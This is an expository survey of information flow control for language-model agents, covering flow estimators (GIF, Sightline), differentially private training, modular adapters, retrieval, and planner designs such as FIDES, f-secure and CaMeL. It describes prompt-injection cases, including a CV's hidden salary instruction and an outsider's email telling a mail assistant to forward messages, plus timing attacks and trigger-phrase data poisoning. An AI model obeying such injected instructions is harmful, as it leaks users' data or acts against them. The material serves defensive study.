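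where both averages are over the noise, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The flow is zero if the noise never changes the probabilities. It is large if different noise leads to different tokens.

Štorek and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that screens job applicants. A CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text.

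#### What "locally sound" means

Computing the mutual information exactly would mean averaging over every possible noise value, which is infeasible. GIF uses a bound that depends only on how the model behaves very close to the actual text. For a small change u in the embeddings, a matrix M gives the resulting change in the next-token probabilities as roughly ½uᵀMu. If M has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, the bound is

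C(τ) = ½ log(1 + τλ₁) + ½ log(1 + τλ₂) + …

Štorek and colleagues call a measure of this kind locally sound if

I(U; Y) ≤ C(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. Their proof that C(τ) meets this condition has three steps:

1. They replace the average next-token probabilities with the probabilities for the original text. This can only raise the measured flow.
2. For small noise, the raised value is ½τ(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) plus an error that shrinks faster than τ.
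3. C(τ) differs from that sum by at most an amount proportional to τ².

The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The proof assumes that the model's response to a small enough change is nearly linear, with an error that grows with the square of the change. It also assumes that suitable constants exist for each text, but the theorem doesn't supply their values, so it gives no numerical limit on the error for any particular amount of noise.

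#### The estimator and the tests

Computing M exactly would require thousands of backward passes through the model for each output token. GIF instead estimates λ₁ + λ₂ + … by averaging zᵀMz, whose expected value is this sum, over random vectors z. By the formula Štorek and colleagues use, getting within 10% of the true value with 95% probability takes 181 multiplications by M. Each multiplication requires a pass forward through the network and a pass back.

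The working system needs much less precision because it uses only the ranking of the input tokens. With the estimator's smallest setting, the ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the exact ranking, whereas the scores were still off by about a third even at the largest setting. But a ranking isn't an upper bound, so the soundness theorem doesn't cover the decisions the system makes from it.

The main test measured how well the highest-ranked tokens separate runs in which the agent violated the policy from runs in which it didn't. The table gives the probability, averaged over six models, that a violating run scores higher than a harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The lower figure in each range is for the top 5 tokens and the higher is for the top 50. Štorek and colleagues wrote their own version of RTBAS for the comparison.

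| Benchmark | GIF | RTBAS (attention) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.75–0.91 | 0.56–0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.84–0.92 | 0.53–0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy) | 0.64–0.75 | 0.54–0.57 |

The scoring used the benchmark's record of which tokens were injected or private, which a real system wouldn't have. GIF clearly did better than attention scores, but its privacy results were modest.

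In a further test, another language model decided whether to allow each action, using only the spans that GIF ranked highest. Its accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.22 times that of the same model with the full record. With a single span on the two injection benchmarks, it needed 27–37% as many tokens as with the full record. GIF is therefore useful for directing a reviewer's attention, but the final decision is again made by a learned model reading text that the attacker may have written.

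### Why a local bound doesn't stop an attacker

GIF's theorem concerns small random changes to one text. An attacker can replace the whole message. Xu and colleagues give a small example that shows how much this matters. Adapted to the mail assistant, let u = 1 stand for a harmless message and u = −1 for an attack, and suppose the assistant sends its summary to the manager with probability

p(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)).

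The message alone determines who receives the summary. The probability that it goes to the attacker is about two in a billion with the harmless message and almost 1 with the attack.

GIF's matrix here is a single number, 400 × p × (1 − p), which is about 0.0000008 for both the harmless message and the attack, because the model's prediction is just as confident in each case. The bound is therefore close to zero for both, so measuring the flow at the attacker's actual message doesn't help. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a small amount of noise around either message almost never reaches the other.

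Xu and colleagues prove that all signals of this kind shrink in proportion to 1 − p, the probability the model gives to other tokens, as long as the model's internal sensitivity stays bounded. Confident answers are common. For one in five of Qwen3-8B's outputs, other tokens had less than 1% of the probability on average. On the most confident fifth of outputs, Xu and colleagues' own implementation of the stronger of two versions of GIF scored 0.63 to 0.75 at separating real flows from absent ones, on the scale used above and depending on the model. Their own method scored 0.91 to 0.96. GIF still detects many attacks on injection benchmarks, but attackers want the model to obey an injected command with high confidence, which is where GIF's signal is weakest.

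The same caution applies when GIF finds no flow. In one of Štorek and colleagues' examples, an agent turns private notes into a public comment that leaves out a neighbour's address, and GIF assigns the address zero flow. This shows that slightly different embeddings would have led to the same comment, but a different address might still have changed it.

Deleting a piece of text and comparing the outputs avoids the problem of small changes, but it can remove labels the output should keep. If a confidential figure appears in two documents, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged, so a test that deletes one document at a time would remove both documents' labels. Siddiqui and colleagues' method doesn't make this mistake, because the model writes the returned text without the deleted document, and that text carries the labels of the documents that remain.

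### A stated error rate

Xu and colleagues accept that any method that removes labels will sometimes be wrong, and try to control how often. Their tool, Sightline, works in three steps:

1. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and answer, and records how strongly each attention head used each input while producing the answer.
2. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, combines these numbers into one score per input.
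3. It removes the labels of inputs that score below a threshold.

Sightline sets the threshold using the scores of inputs known to have affected an output. With 999 such inputs, each from a different family of repositories, and a permitted error rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new input of this kind from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

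At this setting, Sightline wrongly removed about 1% of the labels that mattered and correctly removed 44–66% of those that didn't, depending on the model. In a test on AgentDojo with a permitted error rate of 5%, it removed half of the label creep, and none of 34 attacking tool calls got past an integrity check. Because the sample is small, a true failure rate as high as 8% could still produce no failures in 34 calls, assuming the calls were independent.

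The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the ones that set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to send something different. Xu and colleagues prove that an attention head can give a message a weight of about two in a billion even though replacing that message would change the output. They found no such case in practice, and every one of 11,746 real flows in Qwen3-8B had a weight of at least 1% in at least 11 heads. But these were ordinary prompts, not written to escape detection.

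*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) states the general objection to such estimates. If a check correctly refuses access 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs that exploit the other 1%. The paper calls building a provable defence on a probabilistic component "challenging—perhaps impossible".

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the code that propagates labels as part of the trusted computing base. With the join rule, that code is a few lines that combine labels. If an estimator decides which labels to drop, the trusted computing base also contains a learned component whose input includes the attacker's text.

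Štorek and colleagues are right that zero flow is too strict a requirement for many useful tasks, such as password checking. A password checker is acceptable because each wrong guess reveals a small, known amount of information. A similar limit for a language model would have to hold for every message an attacker could write. Neither GIF nor Sightline provides such a limit, because GIF's bound holds only near the text it measures and Sightline's error rate is an average over ordinary programs.

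## Information that enters a model through training

The join rule gives a model's answer a safe label only if the model's weights, the numbers that developers fit to training data, contain no secret or untrusted information. Training uses each record to adjust the weights, and the weights affect every answer the model gives to anyone. Large models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so an answer can reveal a complete secret from that text.

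If training counts as a computation like any other, the weights get the join of the labels of all the training records. Suppose a company fine-tunes (further trains) its mail assistant on the mailboxes of all fifty employees. Only someone allowed to read every message in every mailbox may then use the assistant, and probably no one is. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023), and treat any wider access to such a model as a declassification.

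The integrity version forbids even more. Developers train language models on web pages, which anyone can write, so the weights and every output are untrusted. The integrity check would then block every consequential tool call the model proposes, even if the context held only the user's own request. Designers such as Costa and colleagues avoid this by assuming the model is trustworthy, which in effect endorses everything in its training data.

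### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result, instead of requiring that it have no effect. A randomised training procedure f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The result here is the trained weights, and δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the factor e^ε doesn't hold.

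With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 2.72. If a model trained without a certain message would produce some phrase with probability 1%, a model trained with the message produces it with probability at most 2.72%. An outsider who starts out 50% sure that the message was in the training data can become at most 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) ≈ 73% sure. Asking the model more questions doesn't raise this limit, because the limit applies to the weights and therefore to anything computed from them.

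Under noninterference, the outsider would stay at 50%. Differential privacy gives the same guarantee only if ε and δ are both zero. A procedure with ε = δ = 0 has to ignore its data altogether, because changing one record at a time can turn any data set into any other. Noninterference with labels allows more use of the data, because an answer can depend fully on the records its reader is allowed to see. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues point out in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) that differential privacy limits what every user gains from the protected data, including users who have permission to read it.

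The guarantee also weakens quickly for related records. Suppose ten messages in a thread mention that the company will cancel Project X. Removing them one at a time takes ten steps, and each step can change a probability by a factor of up to e ≈ 2.72, so together they can change it by up to e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. The limit on the outsider's confidence rises from 73% to 99.995%. The real leak may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out a large one.

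Treating all of one user's data as a single record helps, but colleagues quote and forward each other's mail, so one secret may appear in the data of many users. Wutschitz and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for workplace data. They also note that ε is hard to choose. In theory, only values up to about 1 give meaningful protection, but in practice, models trained with ε as high as 10 have withstood concrete attacks.

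### Training with noisy gradients

Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Abadi and colleagues published the usual private version in 2016. Each step runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch, in which each training example has the same small chance of appearing.
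2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to every coordinate, with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides the total by the expected batch size and uses the result to update the weights.

A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, combines the privacy losses from all the steps into one ε and δ. Simply adding the losses would give a useless bound after thousands of steps, so privacy accounting uses tighter methods that account for the random choice of batches.

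Clipping makes a proof possible because it limits each example's effect on the total gradient to at most C, even though nobody can predict what gradient a large network will produce for a strange message. The noise then hides a change of that size. Like the join rule, this argument does not require proving anything about the network.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on correct code. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library with tools for clipping gradients, adding noise, selecting batches, accounting for privacy loss, and auditing the result. An error in any of the first four could invalidate the stated ε.

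### Type systems that count

A type checker can verify such bounds for ordinary programs. Reed and Pierce's language Fuzz (2010) tracks sensitivity, the most that a result can change when one record changes. For example, a count of the messages that mention a cancellation has sensitivity 1. If a program adds that count to itself, the result has sensitivity 2, because the program uses the data twice. Fuzz combines sensitivities by adding and multiplying them, whereas a label system combines labels by taking their join.

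To publish a count of sensitivity 1, the program adds noise t with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|t|). Changing one message shifts the count by at most 1, so the density at any published value changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Fuzz records ε in its type for random results and adds up the ε values of successive releases. Its soundness theorem guarantees that every program the checker accepts meets the bound in its type, much as Volpano and colleagues' theorem does for noninterference.

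The original Fuzz doesn't support the δ parameter, which the Gaussian noise used in private training requires. Duet (2019), a later language by Near and colleagues, supports both ε and δ and can check programs that train with noisy gradients. Its checker treats gradient clipping as an operation with known sensitivity, so it doesn't have to analyse the model's behaviour.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Developers often apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which does not protect data the model memorised earlier. VaultGemma's bound is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from the δ term.

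A sequence is a piece of text of fixed length, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. The data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If seven sequences contain the same secret, the factor can be e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The team's test for memorisation is somewhat reassuring. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near-copies, while every earlier Gemma model showed some.

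The model lost a good deal of quality, as these scores show (in per cent, higher is better):

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team rates the model about level with non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older training recipe of Gemma 2. Training also took a lot of computation. Averaging over more examples reduces the effect of the noise, so each of the 100,000 steps used a batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise also makes training less stable, according to *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025).

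The largest relative drop is in general knowledge, as the definition would suggest, because a model that no single record can influence much will have trouble learning a fact that appears in only a few records. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of claims in generated texts that were correct. On AI topics, the average was 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B.

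### One module for each label

Tiwari and colleagues avoid the loss by keeping differently labelled data in different weights. They divide the training data into security domains, such as one per project, and start from a model trained on public data. For each domain they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on that domain's records alone, leaving the public weights unchanged. When a user sends a request, the system works as follows:

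1. It looks up which domains the user may read.
2. It compares the request with a summary of each permitted domain and selects the closest few, usually three.
3. It runs the model once with each selected adapter and averages the predictions, giving more weight to adapters that predicted the text so far well.

Changing records in a forbidden domain doesn't affect any of these steps, so the output distribution stays the same. This is probabilistic noninterference with respect to the forbidden domains. The answer's label still has to cover the context and every permitted domain, including those the system didn't select, because their records can affect the selection. If the mail assistant is writing to the manager, step 1 should therefore admit only domains that both the user and the manager may read.

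Other modular models train the selector on all the data, so its choice among permitted modules can reveal something about forbidden ones. *SEQR* (2025) rules out such training where security is strict and instead selects the adapter that responds most strongly to the input.

One of Tiwari and colleagues' selectors seems to have a small leak of this kind. To save time when there are many domains, it sorts them into clusters in advance and searches only the nearest cluster. It computes each cluster's centre from permitted domains only, but the initial sorting uses all domains. A change in a forbidden domain could therefore move a permitted one into another cluster and alter the answer. The slower selector, which compares the request with every permitted domain, doesn't have this problem.

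They tested the design on comments from 50 Reddit forums, treating each forum as a domain. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with access to one forum's adapter had perplexity 11.5% lower on average than the public model's, and access to all 50 adapters lowered it by about 38%. Ordinary fine-tuning on everything, with no protection, lowered it by about 48%. Responses took at most 1.9% longer, but only because three processors ran the three adapters in parallel.

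Separate modules also scale to larger models. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combined a public model with seven modules trained separately on data such as news, code and mathematics. The average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

Shi and colleagues state that removing a module completely removes the influence of its data. This is strictly true only if the developers skip an optional last step, in which each data owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones and the developers tune the selector on all of them together. With that step, a removed data set could still influence the selector through the choice of public documents. Skipping it lowers the average score by about one point, to 51.3.

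A module also reveals some of its training data to anyone allowed to use it. In 10,000 attempts to extract mathematics documents, the module's model alone reproduced 1.6% of them almost exactly, and the combined model reproduced 0.7%. A public model that had never seen the documents reproduced 0.1%. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) combines the two methods by training some adapters on raw data and others on masked or noisy versions, and choosing between them for each request.

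*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that role-specific adapters scale poorly as the number of roles grows and split up knowledge the roles could share. Such adapters suit mail badly because almost every thread has its own set of readers and few threads are long enough to train on.

### Keeping secrets out of the weights

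The other structural option is to train only on public data and fetch private documents when a request arrives. The system searches only the documents that every intended reader may see and puts the best matches in the context. This guarantees noninterference with respect to all other documents, because neither the weights nor the context depends on them. If someone loses access to a document, the next search omits it, whereas a model trained on the document would need retraining.

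Wutschitz and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 predict the abstracts of scientific articles from their opening words. On about 1,900 test articles from the publisher Elsevier, given the first tenth of each abstract, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 10.9 without private data. Perplexity fell to 9.7 when the system could search the authors' other articles, and to 7.8 when it could also search the article itself. When it searched a random author's articles instead, perplexity was 11.2. On a sample of 50 abstracts, retrieval did about as well as a separate model fine-tuned for each group of authors (8.4 and 8.5).

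Fine-tuning one model on all the articles gave only 10.6, but this is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, since the same method made predictions worse on a second collection. Tiwari and colleagues expect systems to need both retrieval, which suits specific questions, and training, which is better for absorbing a writing style or a large body of knowledge. Retrieved documents also bring their labels into the context, so label creep returns there.

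### A database that learned from its users

Retrieval moves the secrets into a database, which may contain learned components of its own. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou et al., 2022) studies systems that use learning only to run faster. One is BAO, which helps a database choose how to compute each answer, for example how to combine several tables. BAO retrains on recent queries from all users. Retraining doesn't change the answers, and each user still sees only permitted data, so this breaks no ordinary access-control rule.

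But the training creates a flow from one user's past queries to the weights, from the weights to the choice of plan, and from the plan to the time another user waits. Schuster and colleagues turned it into an attack:

1. The attacker measures in advance how long a target query takes under each plan, and which plans BAO tends to choose with and without that query in its training data.
2. The attacker sends the query to the shared database and times the answer to the nearest second.
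3. The time reveals the plan, and the plan suggests whether somebody ran the same query recently.

A simulation of this attack used 167 complex queries and training sets of 100. For 47% of the queries, the attacker could find a plan that indicated "not run recently" and was right more than 90% of the time. For 25%, a plan indicated "run recently" with the same reliability. These plans appeared in only 15% and 24% of the relevant cases on average, respectively, so most single attempts would be inconclusive. With learning switched off, the difference in timing almost disappeared. An employee could use such an attack to find out that someone had been calculating redundancy costs for Project X.

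Under the join rule, BAO's weights would carry the labels of all recent queries, and so would the choice of plan and the running time. A timing-sensitive analysis would therefore have flagged the flow. Schuster and colleagues found similar potential leaks in almost every type of learned system they surveyed, including indexes, schedulers and network routing. They suggest private training as a partial defence, but consider some leakage unavoidable in a shared system that adapts to its users, because adapting is the reason for using learning.

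### Poisoned training data

The same flow lets untrusted users change how a system behaves. Planting records in the training data to do this is called poisoning. Schuster and colleagues say that repeating one query often enough would make BAO's learned component useless. They also crashed ALEX, a learned index that adapts to the keys stored in it, by inserting carefully chosen keys. The crash took seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

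Language models are exposed to poisoning because their developers collect text from many sources. In 2025 Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could as easily plant a more harmful behavior, such as a rule for redirecting mail.

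Differential privacy limits poisoning in the same way as leakage, because the bound on one record's influence applies regardless of who wrote it. But an attacker can write many records, and the bound weakens with each one. With ε = 2 per document, 250 documents can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively no limit.

Labels can do more where the system keeps data separate. Such a system could activate only modules trained on trusted records, or retrieve only documents with a trusted label, so that untrusted records elsewhere would have no influence on the answer. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest integrity labels for retrieval. They also warn that an attacker could share a document full of false information with a victim, whose assistant may then retrieve it. A confidentiality check would allow this because the victim is permitted to read the document.

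Both designs still start from a public model, whose weights carry the integrity label of the public data. Google trained VaultGemma on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. It filtered this data for unsafe and sensitive content, but such filtering doesn't establish who wrote a page or why.

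## Agents whose planner does not read untrusted data

The join rule blocks most useful actions once an untrusted message enters the context. A designer can keep the rule and avoid much of this blocking by not showing the message to the model that chooses the actions.

Willison (2023) proposed a design of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from a colleague's email, but an email might contain an instruction to delete all his mail. In his pattern, a planning model chooses the steps and calls the tools but never reads untrusted data. A separate, quarantined model reads that data and only returns values, since it can't call tools. Ordinary code stores those values in variables, so the planning model can have a variable's contents sent without reading them.

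This design protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a message, the message's author can influence which address the model returns, and the planning model will pass that address on without reading it. Later systems therefore combine the two models with labels.

### How FIDES runs a task

FIDES is the full version of the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. On each turn of its planning loop, the planner outputs a request for ordinary code to query a model, call a tool or finish with an answer to the user. The loop labels every message, tool call and argument. Model responses follow the join rule, and a tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and whatever stored data the tool reads. Before each tool call, the loop checks the labels against a policy and blocks the call if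 the check fails.

In the basic agent, every result goes straight into the conversation and raises the conversation's label. FIDES first checks whether the result's label may flow to the conversation's label. If it may not, FIDES stores the result and its label in a variable and puts only the variable's name in the conversation. Otherwise, it repeats the check for each field or list item inside the result. The planning model might therefore receive a list of emails with the dates visible and a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of each email's body. The conversation's label stays the same.

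The planning model can use these names as arguments. Just before the policy check, FIDES replaces each name with the stored value and its label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument, which was impossible in the basic agent.

Two tools let the planner make use of hidden contents:

- `inspect` copies a variable into the conversation, which takes on the variable's label. After the planner has inspected one untrusted variable, FIDES stops hiding untrusted results, because they can no longer raise the label.
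- `query_llm` sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model. The planner also supplies a schema for the answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or a record with a date and participants. Constrained generation forces the answer to fit the schema. FIDES stores it in a new variable, labelled with the join of the labels of the conversation and the variables used.

A schema restricts the form of an answer but doesn't ensure that it's true, so an attacker's message can still cause the quarantined model to return a correctly formatted record with the wrong date.

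### The two policies

FIDES builds its two main policies on the integrity and confidentiality checks from the first mail example. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, restate them in a form that allows separate requirements for each argument:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call may run only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context. Any argument that the policy lists, such as the recipient of a message, must also be trusted.
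- **Permitted flow.** A call may send data d to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(d).

Costa and colleagues' original version of the first policy requires every argument to be trusted. This is safer but would block any summary of untrusted mail.

In the tests, each tool had a rule built from variants of these policies. Deleting an email, booking a hotel or sending money requires a trusted action. Adding people to a calendar event must satisfy both policies, while sending an email must satisfy only one. If the planner's context is trusted when it chooses to send the email, the message may go to someone outside the data's list of readers, because the system treats this as the user's intent. If the context is untrusted, the message may go only to permitted readers. It also must not contain an untrusted link, since opening a link can carry data out.

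### The mail assistant, step by step

Suppose user B asks for a summary of recent mail about Project X and wants it sent to the manager, C. Readers A, B and C may see one thread, and B, C and D may see another. An outsider, E, has sent B a third message with an instruction to forward B's top email to E. FIDES can complete the task with three tool calls:

```
read_emails(topic="Project X")
query_llm(prompt="Summarise the progress", input=#read_emails_0)
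send_message(to=C, message=#query_llm_0)
```

1. The conversation starts with the user's request, which is trusted and public. The planning model asks to read the mail. Reading isn't a consequential action, so the loop allows it.
2. The messages come back with an untrusted label. FIDES stores them in `#read_emails_0`, and the conversation remains trusted.
3. The planning model asks for a summary. The quarantined model reads all three items, including E's instruction. It may obey the instruction by writing something misleading, but it has no tool for sending mail.
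4. FIDES stores the summary in `#query_llm_0` with an untrusted label.
5. The planning model asks to send the summary to C. The decision and the recipient both come from a trusted conversation, so the call satisfies the trusted-action policy, provided that the policy does not require the message text to be trusted too. The loop sends it.

The basic agent would have blocked this summary as well as the theft. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that E can still spoil the contents, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return an empty summary.

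The confidentiality labels cause more trouble. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, so the permitted readers of E's message are B and E. The summary's label is then

{A,B,C} ∩ {B,C,D} ∩ {B,E} = {B},

and the manager isn't a permitted reader. The summary can go out only because the rule for email accepts a trusted action instead. A rule that required both policies would let any outsider block the summary by sending B an email. But accepting either policy means the summary may also reveal things from B's private mail that C has no right to read, and an injected instruction could encourage the quarantined model to include them. Hiding the messages therefore solves the integrity problem in this example but not the confidentiality problem.

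If the planner had inspected the mail instead, its context would have become untrusted, and FIDES would have been as restricted as the basic agent.

### Tasks that depend on the data

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the planner needs to know what the tools return. Let D be the set of possible starting states of the tools' data, such as all possible mailboxes. For each state d, some sequences of tool calls and final answers solve the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every state:

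⋂ solutions(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Otherwise it is data-dependent. The definition is useful only if a reference such as "the result of the first call" counts as the same argument whatever the result contains.

Sending the summary is data-independent, because the same three calls work for any mailbox. The quarantined model has to read the messages, but the planner doesn't. This task is data-dependent: "Check my last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event." Whether the assistant must create an event depends on what the emails say.

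A planner that receives only variable names can solve data-independent tasks but not data-dependent ones. Its context is the same for every mailbox, so a deterministic planning model always makes the same calls. If one sequence of calls works for every mailbox, a good enough model can find it from the request alone. If two mailboxes need different calls, the planner must fail on at least one. Sampling doesn't help much, because the sampled calls would suit the mailbox only by chance.

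FIDES can handle the meeting request by letting the planner read a single yes-or-no answer:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Is there a meeting request?",
          input=#read_emails_0, output=bool)
inspect(#query_llm_0)
query_llm(prompt="Extract the event details",
          input=#read_emails_0, output=event)
set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

If the answer is no, the planner stops after the third call. If it is yes, the conversation contains an untrusted value, and the trusted-action policy blocks the last call. FIDES could make an exception for such small answers, but under the strict policy the user doesn't get the event.

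A request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app is harder still. The list could contain almost any task, so the planner can't prepare a yes-or-no question for each case and has to read the list itself. Afterwards it can look up more information and answer the user, but it can't take consequential actions. It should finish the actions that need a trusted context before it inspects any untrusted data.

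The FIDES planner isn't given the policies, so it may inspect a variable needlessly and block its own next step. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and the rules for each tool. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must give a reason for needing the contents and list the calls it plans to make next. It can also request the user's endorsement of the contents, which keeps the context trusted.

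#### Information in the shape of a result

Hiding the text of a result from the planner may not stop the result from influencing it. In one example from Costa and colleagues' paper, the user asked a simpler variable-passing planner to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planning model saw only variable names in place of the channel names and message texts, but the results still showed how many messages each channel contained. It added Alice to the channel with no messages, without learning the channel's name.

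Anyone who can post messages can change those counts and so influence which channel Alice joins. FIDES would avoid this if each list as a whole had an untrusted label, since it would then put the entire list in a variable. But the planner could not then count the messages without inspecting untrusted data.

### What FIDES proves

Costa and colleagues claim explicit secrecy for the labelled planning loop, a confidentiality guarantee that does not cover implicit flows. In their formal model, the language model is a deterministic function, each variable in the tools' data is labelled public or secret, and the observer sees every write to a public variable.

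Consider a run that starts with the tools' data in state d₁. The definition turns each executed tool call into a function from one state of the data to the next, using the arguments from that run. Queries to the model leave the data unchanged. Composing these functions gives a function g for the whole run. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run,

g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =ʟ d₂,

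where =ʟ means agreement on all public variables.

The function g contains only the calls from the first run, so the condition does not cover whether the agent would have made different calls from d₂. The model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

Taken literally, this definition covers less than the labels do, because it treats the conversation as part of the program instead of as data. Suppose an unprotected agent reads the secret text "cancel in May" and emails it to an outsider. In g, the second call, which sends the email, has that text as a fixed argument, so g sends the same text even when the data contains a different secret. The condition therefore holds even though the agent has leaked the secret. The definition covers secrets that tools copy within their own data, but not secrets that pass through the planner.

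The labels cover this route because the secret text keeps its label when it enters the conversation or a variable. A definition that counted the conversation as data would describe the mechanism better.

The integrity guarantee, a trace property, is that the loop never executes a consequential call that violates its policy. If the labels are correct and the policy requires a trusted action, no text labelled untrusted was in the context when the planner chose the call. According to Garby and colleagues, the FIDES theorem covers a single agent loop that can use any tools but has a fixed control structure.

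### Three other designs

Other systems differ from FIDES mainly in when the planner chooses its steps and which results it may read. The table compares FIDES with f-secure (2024), CaMeL and SPA (2026).

| System | When the planner chooses the steps | Tool results it may read | Check on a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-secure | One at a time | Trusted items only | No integrity check on each argument |
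| FIDES | One at a time | Results that don't raise the context's label, and anything it inspects | The decision, and any arguments the policy lists |
| CaMeL | All at once, as a program | None | A separate policy for each tool |
| SPA | All at once for each request | None, including results from earlier requests | The decision and all arguments, before anything runs |

#### f-secure

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) divides the agent into a planner, an executor and a security monitor. The planner writes one structured step at a time. Each step names a tool or a model, its input and its expected output, and refers to earlier results by number. The executor fetches the data and runs the step. The monitor then gives the planner only the trusted parts of earlier results before the planner writes the next step.

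In one f-secure example, the user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. Two emails come from colleagues and one from an attacker. The monitor checks each email separately, so the planner can read the two genuine budgets and decide whether to write to the manager. Although the task is data-dependent, f-secure can handle it because the decision needs only trusted data.

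Wu and colleagues prove a property they call execution-trace non-compromise. If two collections of information Q₁ and Q₂ agree on everything trusted, then for every request q and every sequence of steps π,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

This is a form of probabilistic noninterference for integrity. It holds even when the planning model samples its answers, and it covers the whole sequence of steps. It does not cover confidentiality, and *SPA* points out that f-secure doesn't check the integrity of every argument. If the plan is to pay an invoice, an attacker can't change the plan but may still supply the account number.

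Costa and colleagues add that the working system lets some implicit flows affect plans. Error handling may be one route. When a step fails, the monitor requests a new one from the planner, so an attacker whose file makes a tool fail might be able to change the plan even though the planner never reads the file.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL also builds on Willison's pattern, but its planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. A quarantined model reads untrusted text when the program needs something from it. For the meeting request, the program might look like this:

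```
mail = read_emails(number=3)
if ask_quarantined("Is there a meeting request?", mail, bool):
    event = ask_quarantined("Extract the details", mail, Event)
    create_event(event)
```

The planning model writes the branch in advance and gets no information about whether the program took it. A program can therefore handle some data-dependent tasks without the planner reading the data, as long as the possible cases can be predicted. The contents of a to-do list can't all be predicted. FIDES lets the planner inspect the list, subject to the restrictions that follow from doing so. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL doesn't offer this option.

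Untrusted data can still supply unsafe values to a fixed program. In a 2025 post, Willison uses the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". Even if the program is correct, the document may go to an attacker if Bob's address comes from untrusted meeting notes. CaMeL attaches metadata, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks this metadata against a policy for that tool. The policy for email might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. Willison wrote that CaMeL addresses a flaw in his own pattern.

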